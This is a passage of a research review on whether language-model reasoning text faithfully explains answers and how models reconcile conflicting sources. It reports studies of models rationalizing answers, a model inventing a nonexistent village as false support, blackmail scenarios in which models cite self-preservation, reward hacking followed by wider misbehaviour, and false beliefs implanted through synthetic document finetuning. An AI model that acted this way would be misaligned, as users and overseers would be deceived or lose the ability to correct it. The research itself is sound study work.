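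The Messi example has two possible explanations, which differ in what the steering changed first inside the model. It may have set the answer, with the false premise following as a justification. Or it may have made the model treat Messi as a basketball player, in which case the model reasoned properly from a false belief and used the text to reach its answer. Cox and colleagues favour the first explanation because of cases like the limes, where the answer flipped even though nothing in the text supported the change. But they steered every token, including those of the answer, so the steering could have acted on the answer directly in those cases. Switching the steering off just before the answer would help to distinguish the two explanations, and so would giving the Messi text to the same model without steering.

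These are also small models answering yes-or-no questions. Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronism questions, and steering changed few answers even on those. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on the reasoning they write, because training rewards text that leads to correct answers. In *Reasoning Theater*, however, two larger reasoning models had often reached their answers to recall questions before writing anything, so the type of question probably matters as well as the type of model.

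#### Predicting when a model will follow a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used probes on a model's activations to predict whether a hint would change its answer. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, and considered only reasoning texts that never mention the hint. A probe applied before the first word of reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole text. A probe applied at the end of the text did better than GPT-5-nano.

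The early probe may have detected the model's uncertainty rather than a settled answer, since a model that doesn't know the answer to a question is more likely to follow a hint. Another result suggests that the hint's influence isn't constant. The hinted option was easy to read from the activations at the start of the reasoning, nearly impossible in the middle, and easy again near the end. The model seems to have returned to the hint when it had to answer, without writing about it.

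*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) is consistent with uncertainty playing a role. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they had strong beliefs about a question, but their reasoning text was more likely to be unfaithful when their beliefs were weak. So finding that reasoning doesn't change a model's answer is poor evidence that the text gives a misleading account of that answer, and vice versa.

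### Whether the answer follows the text

In the last two columns of Cox and colleagues' results, removing the reasoning text changed at most 14 percent of answers on anachronisms, but replacing it with an incorrect text changed more than half. GPT-5 wrote the incorrect texts by making small edits to each model's own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The models usually had an answer in advance, but they often changed it when the text implied the opposite.

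This reasoning therefore isn't post-hoc by Lanham and colleagues' definition, which requires the answer to be guaranteed before the reasoning is written. But the models would seldom have written a text that led to a different answer themselves. If an early leaning affects which premises a model writes down, the text will nearly always agree with the leaning, and the answer will follow from both. The text could then never actually change the answer, even though the answer depends on it.

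In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Gabriel Garcia studied the difference between writing a text and reading a finished one. He gave models complete solutions to school maths problems and corrupted the working, the final line that states the answer, or both. Qwen 2.5-3B then answered correctly at these rates:

| | Correct final line | Wrong final line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct working | 100% | 40% |
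| Corrupted working | 95% | 2% |

The model relied far more on the stated answer than on the working, even though it could use the working. In a related test with the final line removed, it still got 58 percent of problems right. It followed the wrong final line at similar rates whether the solution came from elsewhere (63 percent of cases) or it had written the solution itself (69 percent).

The position of the wrong answer and the size of the model both made a large difference. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong final line 59 percent of the time, but only 2 percent of the time when the same wrong answer appeared above the question. Qwen 2.5-32B followed a wrong final line 1 percent of the time. The larger model evidently checked the line against the working or against its own solution.

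But when the smaller models wrote their own solutions, they rarely had the right answer after the first step. Garcia stopped them there and asked for an answer. Of the problems they went on to solve, the 3-billion-parameter model had already answered 3.5 percent correctly, and the 7-billion-parameter model 4.1 percent. So a model can work out an answer step by step as it writes, and still copy the last line when it is given a finished text.

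This complicates experiments that supply a model with reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced models' reasoning with reasoning of similar length about a different question. The probability of the original answer fell in every model, and the paper concludes that the models weren't using the text only as room for hidden computation. But the replacement would usually have argued for a different answer and may have stated it, so copying could have caused much of the drop. Dalton likewise found that reasoning traces ending in a wrong answer clearly affected the output on problems that the models solved correctly without reasoning.

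Some models don't use the content of their reasoning text to reach their answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained networks about the size of GPT-2, a model from 2019, on school maths problems paired with the working for unrelated problems. The networks learned to answer 82 percent of similar problems correctly without ever producing a valid solution. The training had made the working useless for finding the answer, so they had to find it some other way. Ordinary training makes good working useful, so this result shows that such models are possible but not that they are typical.

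### Which sentences change the outcome

Pasted text can mislead in these ways, so some researchers let the model write its own alternatives. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 solutions to hard maths problems by a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. To measure the importance of a sentence *S*, they returned to the point just before it and had the model continue 100 times, then did the same from the point just after it. They discarded continuations that began with a sentence similar to *S*, and computed

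importance(*S*) = D_KL( answers without *S* ‖ answers with *S* )

where D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A sentence scores zero if the model reaches the same answers equally often without it.

By this measure, the most important sentences stated a plan or expressed doubt, often by going back on an earlier step. Sentences that carried out calculations mattered less. Early answering, applied to the same texts, ranked the calculations highest. The two results are compatible because a forced answer changes when the model finishes a calculation, but the plan may already have made that calculation inevitable. In the hotel example, early answering might give more weight to the sentence stating that the notice is more recent, while resampling would give more weight to the earlier decision to compare dates.

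This method can also test a reason that a model gives for its own behaviour. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenarios, where an AI system faces replacement, four reasoning models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A model might express the same idea later if such a sentence was removed, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. Sentences about self-preservation took one to four attempts to eliminate, fewer than any other kind of sentence, and their absence hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

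Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival was closer to rationalization than to a cause of the choice. That is a reasonable conclusion about the sentences themselves. But resampling a sentence changes only the text, not the prompt or the weights, so a drive for self-preservation could still have influenced the choice without those sentences.

Stated reasons can also influence a decision without fully explaining it. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for the name. Sentences in the model's reasoning that described a candidate as overqualified made rejection more likely. But changing the sex or ethnicity suggested by the name changed how likely the model was to raise particular points, which helped explain biases in its decisions. A reader could confirm that each stated reason was relevant and affected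 the decision, and still miss the bias.

### Reconciling text on demand

A passage that reconciles two sources has the same structure as these examples. If the model already favours the notice, it can point out that the notice is recent. If it favours the guidebook, it can point out that guidebooks have editors and that anyone can post a notice. Both points are true, so the model wouldn't need to invent a premise the way the steered model did about Messi. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a model that had made its choice on other grounds would find such a passage hard to write.

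A model that can write this way may not usually do so. Cox and colleagues installed the wrong answer themselves, and the rates that Arcuschin and colleagues measured without interfering were mostly low. Those rates could be underestimates, though, because swapping the names exposes a rationalization only if the swap also reverses which answer is right or which argument the model uses. A model that always trusts official letterheads but always gives some other reason would pass this test.

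An experimenter could adapt their method to conflicting sources by swapping the order of the guidebook and the notice, keeping their text the same, and asking in some runs whether the hotel is open and in others whether it has closed. A model that weighs the sources should follow the same one each time and give the same reasons. If its answer instead follows whichever source came last, and its reasoning cites the notice's recent date in one run and the guidebook's careful editing in the next, then the order determined the answer and the model produced the reasons afterwards.

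## Reasoning text when a document contradicts what the model knows

A knowledge conflict arises when a document in the context contradicts what a model learned in training, as the tourist leaflet did. These conflicts provide the most direct evidence on whether a model reconciles beliefs, because a single answer can't agree with both sources. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes them from conflicts between documents, like the guidebook and the notice, and from contradictions within what the model learned. Contradictions of this last kind lead the model to give different answers when a question is reworded, as Gemini did about Californian ZIP codes.

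### What predicts which side wins

Early studies seemed to disagree about how often models follow a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the right name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their learned answer about 47 percent of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96 percent of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to how the passages were made. When only the name has changed, the rest of the passage still fits the original answer, which is evidence against the wrong name.

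Jeripity Venkata then gave five models 450 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions such as who directed a film, each with a sentence asserting a wrong answer. In one version, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer when the user brought up the new source. A smaller test with 100 questions told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model followed the document:

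| Model | Document alone | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

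The instruction mattered most. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed it every time.

Fame mattered too, once the model's own answer was in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata measured it by Wikipedia page views and fitted

log odds of following the document = constant + β · log(page views + 1)

with β between −0.38 and −0.50, depending on the model. If the page views rise by a factor of 2.7, the odds of following the document fall by 31 to 40 percent. (The trend for Gemini is not robust.) This is roughly what weighing should look like. A model that has met a fact in thousands of texts should need stronger evidence to give it up, just as a larger starting term in Bayes' rule takes more evidence to outweigh.

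But on many of the obscure questions, such as who directed a film, the models may have been guessing, and so had little belief to weigh against the document. Without any document, the five models answered only 40 to 62 percent of all the questions correctly. In another version of the test, Llama followed the document 83 percent of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 57 percent of the time when it had been right. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) set a stricter standard, counting a model as holding a belief only if it gave the same answer to every rewording of a question and also rejected the alternative.

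Nobody has found a fixed part of the network that settles these conflicts. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. Some seemed to promote the document's answer and others the learned one, but *Memory vs. Context?* cites work from 2025 in which heads switched roles when the conflict changed slightly.

### Opposite answers from similar reasoning

If reasoning text determines whether a model follows a document or a fact it has learned, the text should differ when the model's choice differs. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested this with 200 PopQA questions, half about very famous subjects and half about very obscure ones. The study's count of eight models includes Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash twice each, with and without hidden thinking.

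The main comparison used the obscure questions under two prompts. In the source prompt, after the question and the model's earlier answer, the user said they had found a source with a different answer. In the own-knowledge prompt, the user asked the model to answer from its own knowledge and warned that the document below might contain errors. Under both prompts, the model reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered.

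About 360 pairs of responses gave a clear answer under both prompts. In 71 of those pairs, the same model followed the document under one prompt and kept the correct answer under the other. To compare the reasoning, Jeripity Venkata used a small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. The similarity of two texts with lists **u** and **v** is

(**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

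which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

| Two reasoning texts by the same model | Average similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Same question, same answer | 0.817 |
| Same question, opposite answers | 0.784 |
| Different questions | 0.140 |

Same-answer and opposite-answer pairs also differed only modestly on a second measure, based on shared sequences of words. Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of the text presents what the model knows about the subject, which stays the same whichever answer it gives, and that only a small amount of justification changes.

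In one pair of texts, which Claude wrote without hidden thinking, the question was about Tsutomu Seki's occupation and the document's answer was "politician". Under the source prompt, Claude wrote that Seki is a Japanese amateur astronomer who co-discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965, and that he also plays the guitar and runs a music school. It added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who is a politician, and accepted the document's answer. Under the own-knowledge prompt, it again described Seki as an astronomer and guitar teacher and mentioned the 1965 comet, but it wrote that "politician" didn't match what it knew and rejected the document's answer. The two texts had a similarity of 0.916, and Claude rated its confidence at 4 both times.

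GPT-4o's reasoning was less similar by 0.132 when its answers differed, the only statistically reliable difference among the eight models. Under the source prompt, its reasoning tended to cite specific facts, such as a birthplace in Norway, while under the own-knowledge prompt it stated that the model had no specific knowledge.

### Whether the similar text is idle

Only the Seki text that followed the document includes the premise that there are two people called Tsutomu Seki. This premise resolves the conflict because the document can be right about one and Claude's memory right about the other. Claude may have invented the premise to justify an answer it had already chosen, as the steered model may have done in the Messi example. But the two Seki texts give different arguments for their opposite conclusions.

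Such a difference barely changes a similarity score, because the reasoning texts averaged about 180 tokens and a decisive sentence of 20 tokens makes up only a ninth of that. Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. This was reasonable, because the prompts alone would have produced different phrases of this kind. But a model that is weighing its memory against a document will use the same phrases to indicate which one it relies on, so removing them also removes part of what the study was looking for.

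The prompts also gave the models a reason to answer differently. A librarian might recite the same facts about Seki both times, but answer from memory when you ask for her own view and defer to your source when you tell her you have found one. A better test would run a single prompt many times and compare the runs that end in opposite answers, so that the instructions couldn't explain the difference.

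Even then, we should expect opposite answers mostly in close cases. Suppose the document adds 2.0 to the log odds of "politician". The model will lean towards that answer if its memory subtracts 1.9, and away from it if its memory subtracts 2.1. The evidence is the same in both cases and has almost the same weight, so an honest account would read almost the same. The model may really be weighing the evidence without writing that down.

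Each model has few opposite-answer pairs, from 3 for DeepSeek R1 to 13 for Gemini with thinking. If we weight each model's difference by its number of pairs, GPT-4o's 12 pairs account for about two thirds of the overall gap of 0.033. The other models may therefore change their reasoning even less than the average change, but with so few pairs the study could easily have missed a real change in any of them. The study also left out responses that matched neither answer, which made up 22 to 51 percent of responses to the obscure questions under the source prompt. Some of those were hedges, where a model is most likely to write openly about an unresolved conflict.

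I think the study establishes the narrower point that readers can't predict a model's answer from only the facts it recites about Seki. They also have to look at how the model deals with the contradiction, and perhaps at more than the displayed text.

#### Hidden thinking and stated confidence

Some models write hidden thinking before the reasoning that users see. In the opposite-answer pairs from these models, the hidden texts had an average similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.787 for the displayed texts. Jeripity Venkata infers that the displayed text smooths over differences present in the hidden thinking. Nearly all of the gap came from Gemini's 13 pairs, and Claude's 7 pairs showed none. The gap would also appear if hidden thinking varied more from one prompt to the next, so supporting the inference requires the same comparison for pairs with matching answers.

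The confidence ratings carried a little information that the recited facts didn't. Among obscure subjects, a model's confidence was unrelated to the subject's fame, but it correlated with whether the model had known the particular fact (0.134). Models that rated their confidence lower were also more likely to follow the document. Jeripity Venkata advises people who monitor models to prefer these ratings to the argument. But the correlation accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation, and the ratings would not have helped with Seki. The model also gave each rating after its reasoning and just before its answer, so it may have produced a number that fits both.

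Models sometimes invented support for the document. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, though no such village exists. A reader would think Llama had checked the document against its memory and found that they agreed. Llama claimed to know the document's answer independently in roughly 9 percent of the cases where it followed the document, after a correction for false alarms.

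### Flagging a conflict

To avoid testing models on facts they never knew, Luo, Rath and colleagues kept a question for *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (2026) only if each of five frontier models answered it correctly at least 80 percent of the time without a document. The questions came from two existing sets of knowledge conflicts and from university-level exams in health, psychology and economics. For each exam question, another model wrote an encyclopaedia-style article supporting a wrong answer. In one article, it wrote that a patient with a stab wound to the chest needed air or fluid drained from around the lungs, when the right treatment was to drain the sac around the heart.

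The models read the document and the question, wrote a justification of two to four sentences, and then answered. A judge model checked whether the justification, or any reasoning before it, explicitly noted a conflict between the document's main claim and what the model knew. The models adopted the document's answer in most cases on every set of documents except one, which was openly counterfactual. They noted the conflict in only about a third of their justifications, though every prompt contained one. The psychology articles misled the models most often, and the models noted the conflict least often when reading them.

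Luo and colleagues distinguish silent adoption, in which a model follows the document without registering a conflict, from flagged adoption, in which it notes the conflict but still follows the document. Silent adoption was much more common. Flagged adoption was most visible in Gemini and Qwen.

A model's reasoning can flag a conflict that its answer to the user doesn't mention. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro noted the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, while Claude Sonnet 5 noted it more often in its justifications. So when one of the first three models appeared to miss a conflict, it had sometimes noticed the conflict but not reported it.

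#### Why flagging may not cause resistance

In every model, justifications that flagged the conflict were much more likely to end in the learned answer. This may be because an obviously false document is easier both to notice and to reject, rather than because writing about the conflict helps the model resist it. Suppose half of the documents are implausible, and a model flags 80 percent of these and, independently, rejects 80 percent. Suppose it flags 10 percent of the plausible documents and, independently, rejects 10 percent. It will then reject 72 percent of the documents it flags and 23 percent of those it doesn't, even though flagging has no effect on its answer.

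Luo and colleagues found signs of this in a second experiment, where users asked for help with realistic tasks, such as updating a hospital protocol using one of the false documents. As the documents became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. The share that did the task as requested rose from about 80 percent to nearly all, though Claude accounted for almost all of that rise. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because doing the task differs from choosing the document's answer on an exam question.

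The model's choice of answer could also lead to the flag, rather than the other way around. A model already set to keep its learned answer has to justify it in two to four sentences, directly below a document that contradicts it, which is hard to do without mentioning the disagreement, whereas a model set to follow the document can just cite it. Flags would then be more common when the model resists the document, even if every answer were settled before the first word of reasoning. An experimenter could test this by inserting or removing the flag while keeping the document fixed, and measuring how much of the effect runs through the text.

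Flagged adoption is not always a failure to reconcile, either. The prompt for the exam questions didn't specify whether the models should answer from the document or from their own knowledge, so a model might note that the article is wrong and still accept the article's answer in Bratman's sense, using it for the task without believing it.

#### Objections that change little

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, examined cases where this excuse applies less, because the model had to give its own estimate. The model read a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source reported a statistically impossible 95 percent confidence interval, only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400.

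When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.5 the claim on its own and asked for a statistical review, it identified the flaw every time. When the claim appeared in the thread, the six models tested gave the impossible numbers nearly as much weight as valid ones. The five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the customer figure in 12 to 29 percent of cases. Even when they questioned it, they endorsed the source about half the time or more.

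In one example, the other sources put the figure at around 82 percent and an analyst called Andre put it at 49. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Andre's interval was suspicious and that "something seems off". It then decided to give his analysis significant weight anyway, and estimated 52 to 55 percent. Pradhan and Goley measure a source's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's figure − average of the others)

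which is 0 if the model ignores the source and 1 if it adopts the source's figure. Sonnet's estimate works out at between 0.82 and 0.91. It had written down a good reason to discount Andre's figure and barely discounted it.

This looks like a fragment in Elga and Rayo's sense, since the models could use their knowledge of statistics when reviewing a claim but rarely when combining several. Activations in two open-weight models fit that description, as probes could distinguish valid from impossible numbers when the claim stood alone but did little better than chance when it was part of a thread. The probes were tested on subjects they hadn't been trained on, so the models may still have represented the flaw in a way specific to each subject.

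### Tampering with the written resolution

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), Chen, Qian and colleagues came closer to testing whether models use the reasoning text to reconcile the conflict. They had models resolve each conflict in five written steps: give the document's answer, give the model's own answer, compare them, identify the claim that causes the conflict, and decide. On 2,250 questions with misleading documents, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 63.0 to 78.1 percent. When they inserted a sentence into the reasoning stating that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the document completely, Gemini's accuracy fell to 28.0 percent.

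The five steps also improved accuracy for three Claude models, by 2 to 5 percentage points. But the inserted sentence changed their accuracy very little, and two of them did slightly better with it. Gemini's answer therefore seems to have depended on its written resolution in a way that Claude's didn't, even though both models used the same format and benefited from it. Claude may have resolved the conflict without the text, or it may have detected that the inserted sentence was false and corrected for it, as GPT-4 did with swapped-in steps in Paul and colleagues' experiment.

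The Gemini result has weaknesses too. The inserted sentence is partly an instruction to trust the document, so instruction-following could explain much of the drop. Chen and colleagues found that telling Gemini to override documents that contradict established facts raised its accuracy to 73.5 percent, achieving about two thirds of the gain from the five steps. When the documents were accurate, the five steps lowered its accuracy from 84.9 to 67.2 percent. If the steps had made Gemini better at weighing sources, it would have rejected more bad documents without rejecting so many good ones.

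Reasoning text can also become one of the conflicting sources. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had models reason from an article, then replaced the article with a version that supported a different answer, such as a different birthplace for the comedian Jimmy Fallon. When a model continued straight from its old reasoning to an answer, it repeated the outdated conclusion in 66 to 87 percent of cases. When the researchers sent the same reasoning and the new article in a fresh request, three models followed the new article 30 to 61 percentage points more often.

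So a written conclusion can easily outweigh evidence that is still in the model's context. Li and colleagues also found that, in two Qwen3 models, keeping only the last line of the reasoning preserved nearly all of the accuracy that the full text gave. This shows that two nearly identical texts can differ in the one line that the answer depends on. It doesn't show that a premise like Claude's second Tsutomu Seki would matter as much, because the last line usually states the answer.

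### Position in the prompt

In Li and colleagues' fresh request, the new article came after the old reasoning, but in the continuation the old reasoning came last. For two of the three models, this order accounted for most of the difference between the two arrangements. The models' apparent judgement about which source is better may therefore be partly a preference for whatever they read most recently.

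When documents conflict with one another, models seem to favor the first one. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave seven models sets of conflicting documents and asked for balanced summaries. They estimated each document's contribution by how much its presence raised the probability that a separate small model assigned to the summary. When the documents described different people with the same name, the first document accounted for 69 percent of the total contribution with Llama 3.1 8B. There were about three documents per question, so an equal share would have been roughly 34 percent. When the documents took opposing sides of an argument, the first accounted for 35 percent with the same model. Those questions had four or five documents each, so an equal share would have been roughly 22 percent.

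The first document might have been better or more relevant, so Yang and colleagues shuffled the order. Whichever document came first still contributed most, with 59 and 47 percent. A summary may therefore give one side more space, as if its case were stronger, because the user pasted that side first. The measure has limits. A document can make a summary more probable without shaping the model's view, and the model's task here was to represent every side instead of choosing one.

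The lean towards the first document was already present before the model wrote anything. Yang and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, with each document alone and with all of them together. If the model had given the documents equal weight, the activations for the full set should have been close to the average of the activations for the single documents. In Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, they leaned towards the first document at every layer. A probe could usually tell conflicting documents from consistent ones in the middle and later layers, so a failure to detect the conflict doesn't explain the lean.

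Steering the activations back towards the average made Llama better at questions where only one document was right. When Yang and colleagues steered every token, its accuracy rose from 19.5 to 38.7 percent on conflicts between documents from different dates, and from 24.8 to 37.0 percent on conflicts that took several steps of inference. When they steered only the first step of writing, accuracy still rose to 25.7 and 32.0 percent. The model's conclusions therefore depended at least partly on its state when it began to write.

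## Whether the reconciliation lasts beyond the reasoning text

Suppose a model compares the tourist leaflet with what it learned in training, writes a sensible paragraph explaining why the leaflet is wrong, and gives the user the right direction for the street. Another user then pastes the same leaflet into a new conversation. That conversation doesn't contain the paragraph and the model's weights haven't changed, so the model may reject the leaflet's claim again or copy it. Reasoning text could therefore fully reconcile two claims in one conversation without making the model any more likely to reconcile them in the next.

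### A conversation's belief and a model's belief

To compare what a model believes in one conversation with what it believes in general, we need a measure of how strongly it believes something. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose one that uses only the model's next-token probabilities. Ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, such as "yes" and "indeed", to get as(*p*). Do the same for the replies that disagree to get ds(*p*). The model's credence in *p* is then

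cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

If the model would agree with probability 0.6, disagree with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoid the question, its credence is 0.75. The definition doesn't work for a model that lies.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in a model's answers or actions between an empty context and one that contains some text *c*. In terms of credence, the shift is

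cr(*p* | *c*) − cr(*p* | nothing)

The first term is the conversation's belief and the second is the model's. Reasoning text can change only the first.

The leaflet conflict returns only when somebody supplies the leaflet. A conflict within the weights, such as Gemini's opposite rules about Californian ZIP codes, can resurface in any conversation, so it is a better test of whether anything has unified the model's beliefs. The result still depends on whether we count the model or each conversation as the believer. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the requirement that beliefs held at the same time be consistent from requirements on how beliefs change over time. Two simultaneous conversations that disagree make the model inconsistent if it is the believer, but if each conversation is a separate believer, they only disagree, as two people might.

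A model's beliefs can also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model's activations can represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and non-factual at the end, or the reverse. This happened with claims related to the conversation, while general knowledge mostly stayed the same. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that when a model repeatedly answers the same kind of question, its answer probabilities drift at first and then stabilize.

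### Putting a false belief into the weights

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied lasting beliefs by creating them with a method called synthetic document finetuning. They started with several paragraphs describing a world in which some false claim is true, including background and consequences. A language model then planned, wrote and revised textbook passages, news articles and other documents set in that world. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

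They did this for 24 false claims. Some were plausible claims about recent events. Others were subtle technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible, which they called egregious, included the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. For comparison, they put each claim in the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, using the most convincing of 20 versions. They judged the depth of a belief in three ways:

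| Measure | Tests | Claim in the prompt | Claim trained into the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generality | Practical tasks, indirect consequences, rough estimates of related quantities | Model mostly uses the claim | Model mostly uses the claim |
| Robustness | Warnings that the claim may be false, requests for criticism, debate with another model | Model often abandons the claim | Model mostly keeps the claim, unless it is egregious |
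| Internal representation | Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones | Standard probes mostly read the claim as true | Standard probes mostly read the claim as true, unless it is egregious |

The first row shows why the last two are needed. If we judged models only by how they completed tasks, a model with the claim in its prompt would look much like one with the claim in its weights.

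One false claim was that Kansas voters passed an amendment by 52 percent to 48 in August 2022, removing abortion protections from the state constitution. They actually rejected it. The researchers told both models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model then answered correctly, while the trained model repeated that the amendment had passed.

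Slocum and colleagues also asked questions where a false answer would cause harm. When the claim was a subtle falsehood or a falsehood about past events, a model told to pretend it was true abandoned it much more often than a model trained on it. Changing the stakes is a way to distinguish belief from acceptance in Bratman's sense, and the trained claims behaved more like beliefs.

Training can also implant a claim that the model has good reason to reject. In one version, every training document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. When asked, models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as training on documents without the notice.

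#### Beliefs that depend on the context

A model may not believe what it asserts in a conversation, even for the length of that conversation. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false. The role-play prompts changed what the models said but hardly changed how their activations represented the truth of those claims. Slocum and colleagues' prompts did change the readings of their standard probes, perhaps because those prompts presented the claim as true instead of asking the model to play someone who believed it. This comparison is tentative because the two studies also presented statements to their probes differently.

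Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to treat whatever appeared inside a special tag as its own knowledge, then tested it on false claims it had never seen. Before this training, the model acted on such a claim, without citing the prompt as its source, in 9 percent of responses to simple questions. This rose to 65 percent after training on 100 other claims and 86 percent after training on 10,000. When the tag held a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" were no more prominent in the trained model's activations than when it held a true one.

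The model holds the belief only while the tag is in the context, but its weights make it ready to believe the claim. When a user asked whether the model was sure and then cited authorities against the claim, a model given the claim in the tag abandoned it more often than a model trained on it. A model can therefore hold something close to a belief that is specific to one conversation, though it is less stable than a belief from training.

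### Using a claim and rejecting it

The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that relied on the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false. This is a clear case of fragmentation. In Elga and Rayo's terms, the model's row for solving problems contains a different law of gravity from its row for criticising text.

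The request to find a falsehood can't explain the result by itself. It implied that there was a falsehood, so the model may have picked the likeliest candidate, but models given the same request usually failed to find the implanted falsehood when it was more plausible. The model must still have had information about the true law, which it used when asked to find a falsehood but not when solving the physics problems. Telling a model that another model had written the text made it somewhat better at finding the errors.

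Later training can expose a division that ordinary questions don't reveal. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. This means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test, for example by ending a program before the test can check it. The model then praised reward hacking, approved of its own attempts at it and defended this view in debate.

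Models that learn to reward hack can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as blackmailing people or framing a colleague. Telling a model that hacking is acceptable while it learns to hack prevents most of this misbehaviour, so Jose and Stastny expected that a model which already believed hacking was acceptable might also be protected. But after learning to hack, the models trained on the documents misbehaved more, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't seen them.

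The implanted view determined what the model said about hacking but not what it learned from hacking. Documents that linked hacking to particular ethical stances it had not previously been associated with did affect what the model learned from later training. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one. A model could therefore pass most of Slocum and colleagues' behavioural tests while the belief it was supposed to give up still shapes what it learns.

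### Whether more thinking removes a false belief

Watson's beliefs became more unified as he thought. If reasoning text worked the same way, a model given enough time should detect that a false belief in its weights conflicts with its other beliefs. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six implanted claims. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought, requested increasingly rigorous analysis, told the model to imagine thinking for anything from five seconds to a working day, or forced it to write an exact number of tokens. Each time, they also told it to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether anything contradicted that knowledge.

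None of the four methods consistently weakened the false beliefs. The researchers stopped the reasoning at 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that. Many models now reason for much longer. The researchers suggest that training hadn't given this model any reason to question its firmly held beliefs.

#### The cake trace

One of the six claims was that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F, when it is actually 350°F. In one trace, Qwen acknowledged that 350°F is common advice, compared the two temperatures, and decided that 450°F was best.

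This text looks like reconciliation because it states both claims, gives the true one some credit and chooses between them, but Qwen kept the implanted claim after writing down a strong reason to reject it. If common advice is 350°F, then 450°F is hardly the standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly called Andre's figures suspicious and then relied on them.

Across the experiment, the model was about as likely to side with the implanted claims when it did little or no thinking as when it did more. That suggests that passages like this one seldom decide the outcome, though this one may have. To find out, an experimenter could stop the trace just after Qwen mentions the common advice and have Qwen continue from there many times, as Bogdan and colleagues did with maths problems. Whatever the result, the reasoning doesn't change the model itself, which will still have the same conflicting beliefs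 when the next user asks about cakes.

#### Early commitments

Slocum and colleagues also checked how often a trace switched between favouring the truth and favouring the falsehood from beginning to end. This happened in at most 10 percent of traces for every type of claim. Switches on egregious claims were usually towards the truth, while those on more plausible claims were usually towards the falsehood.

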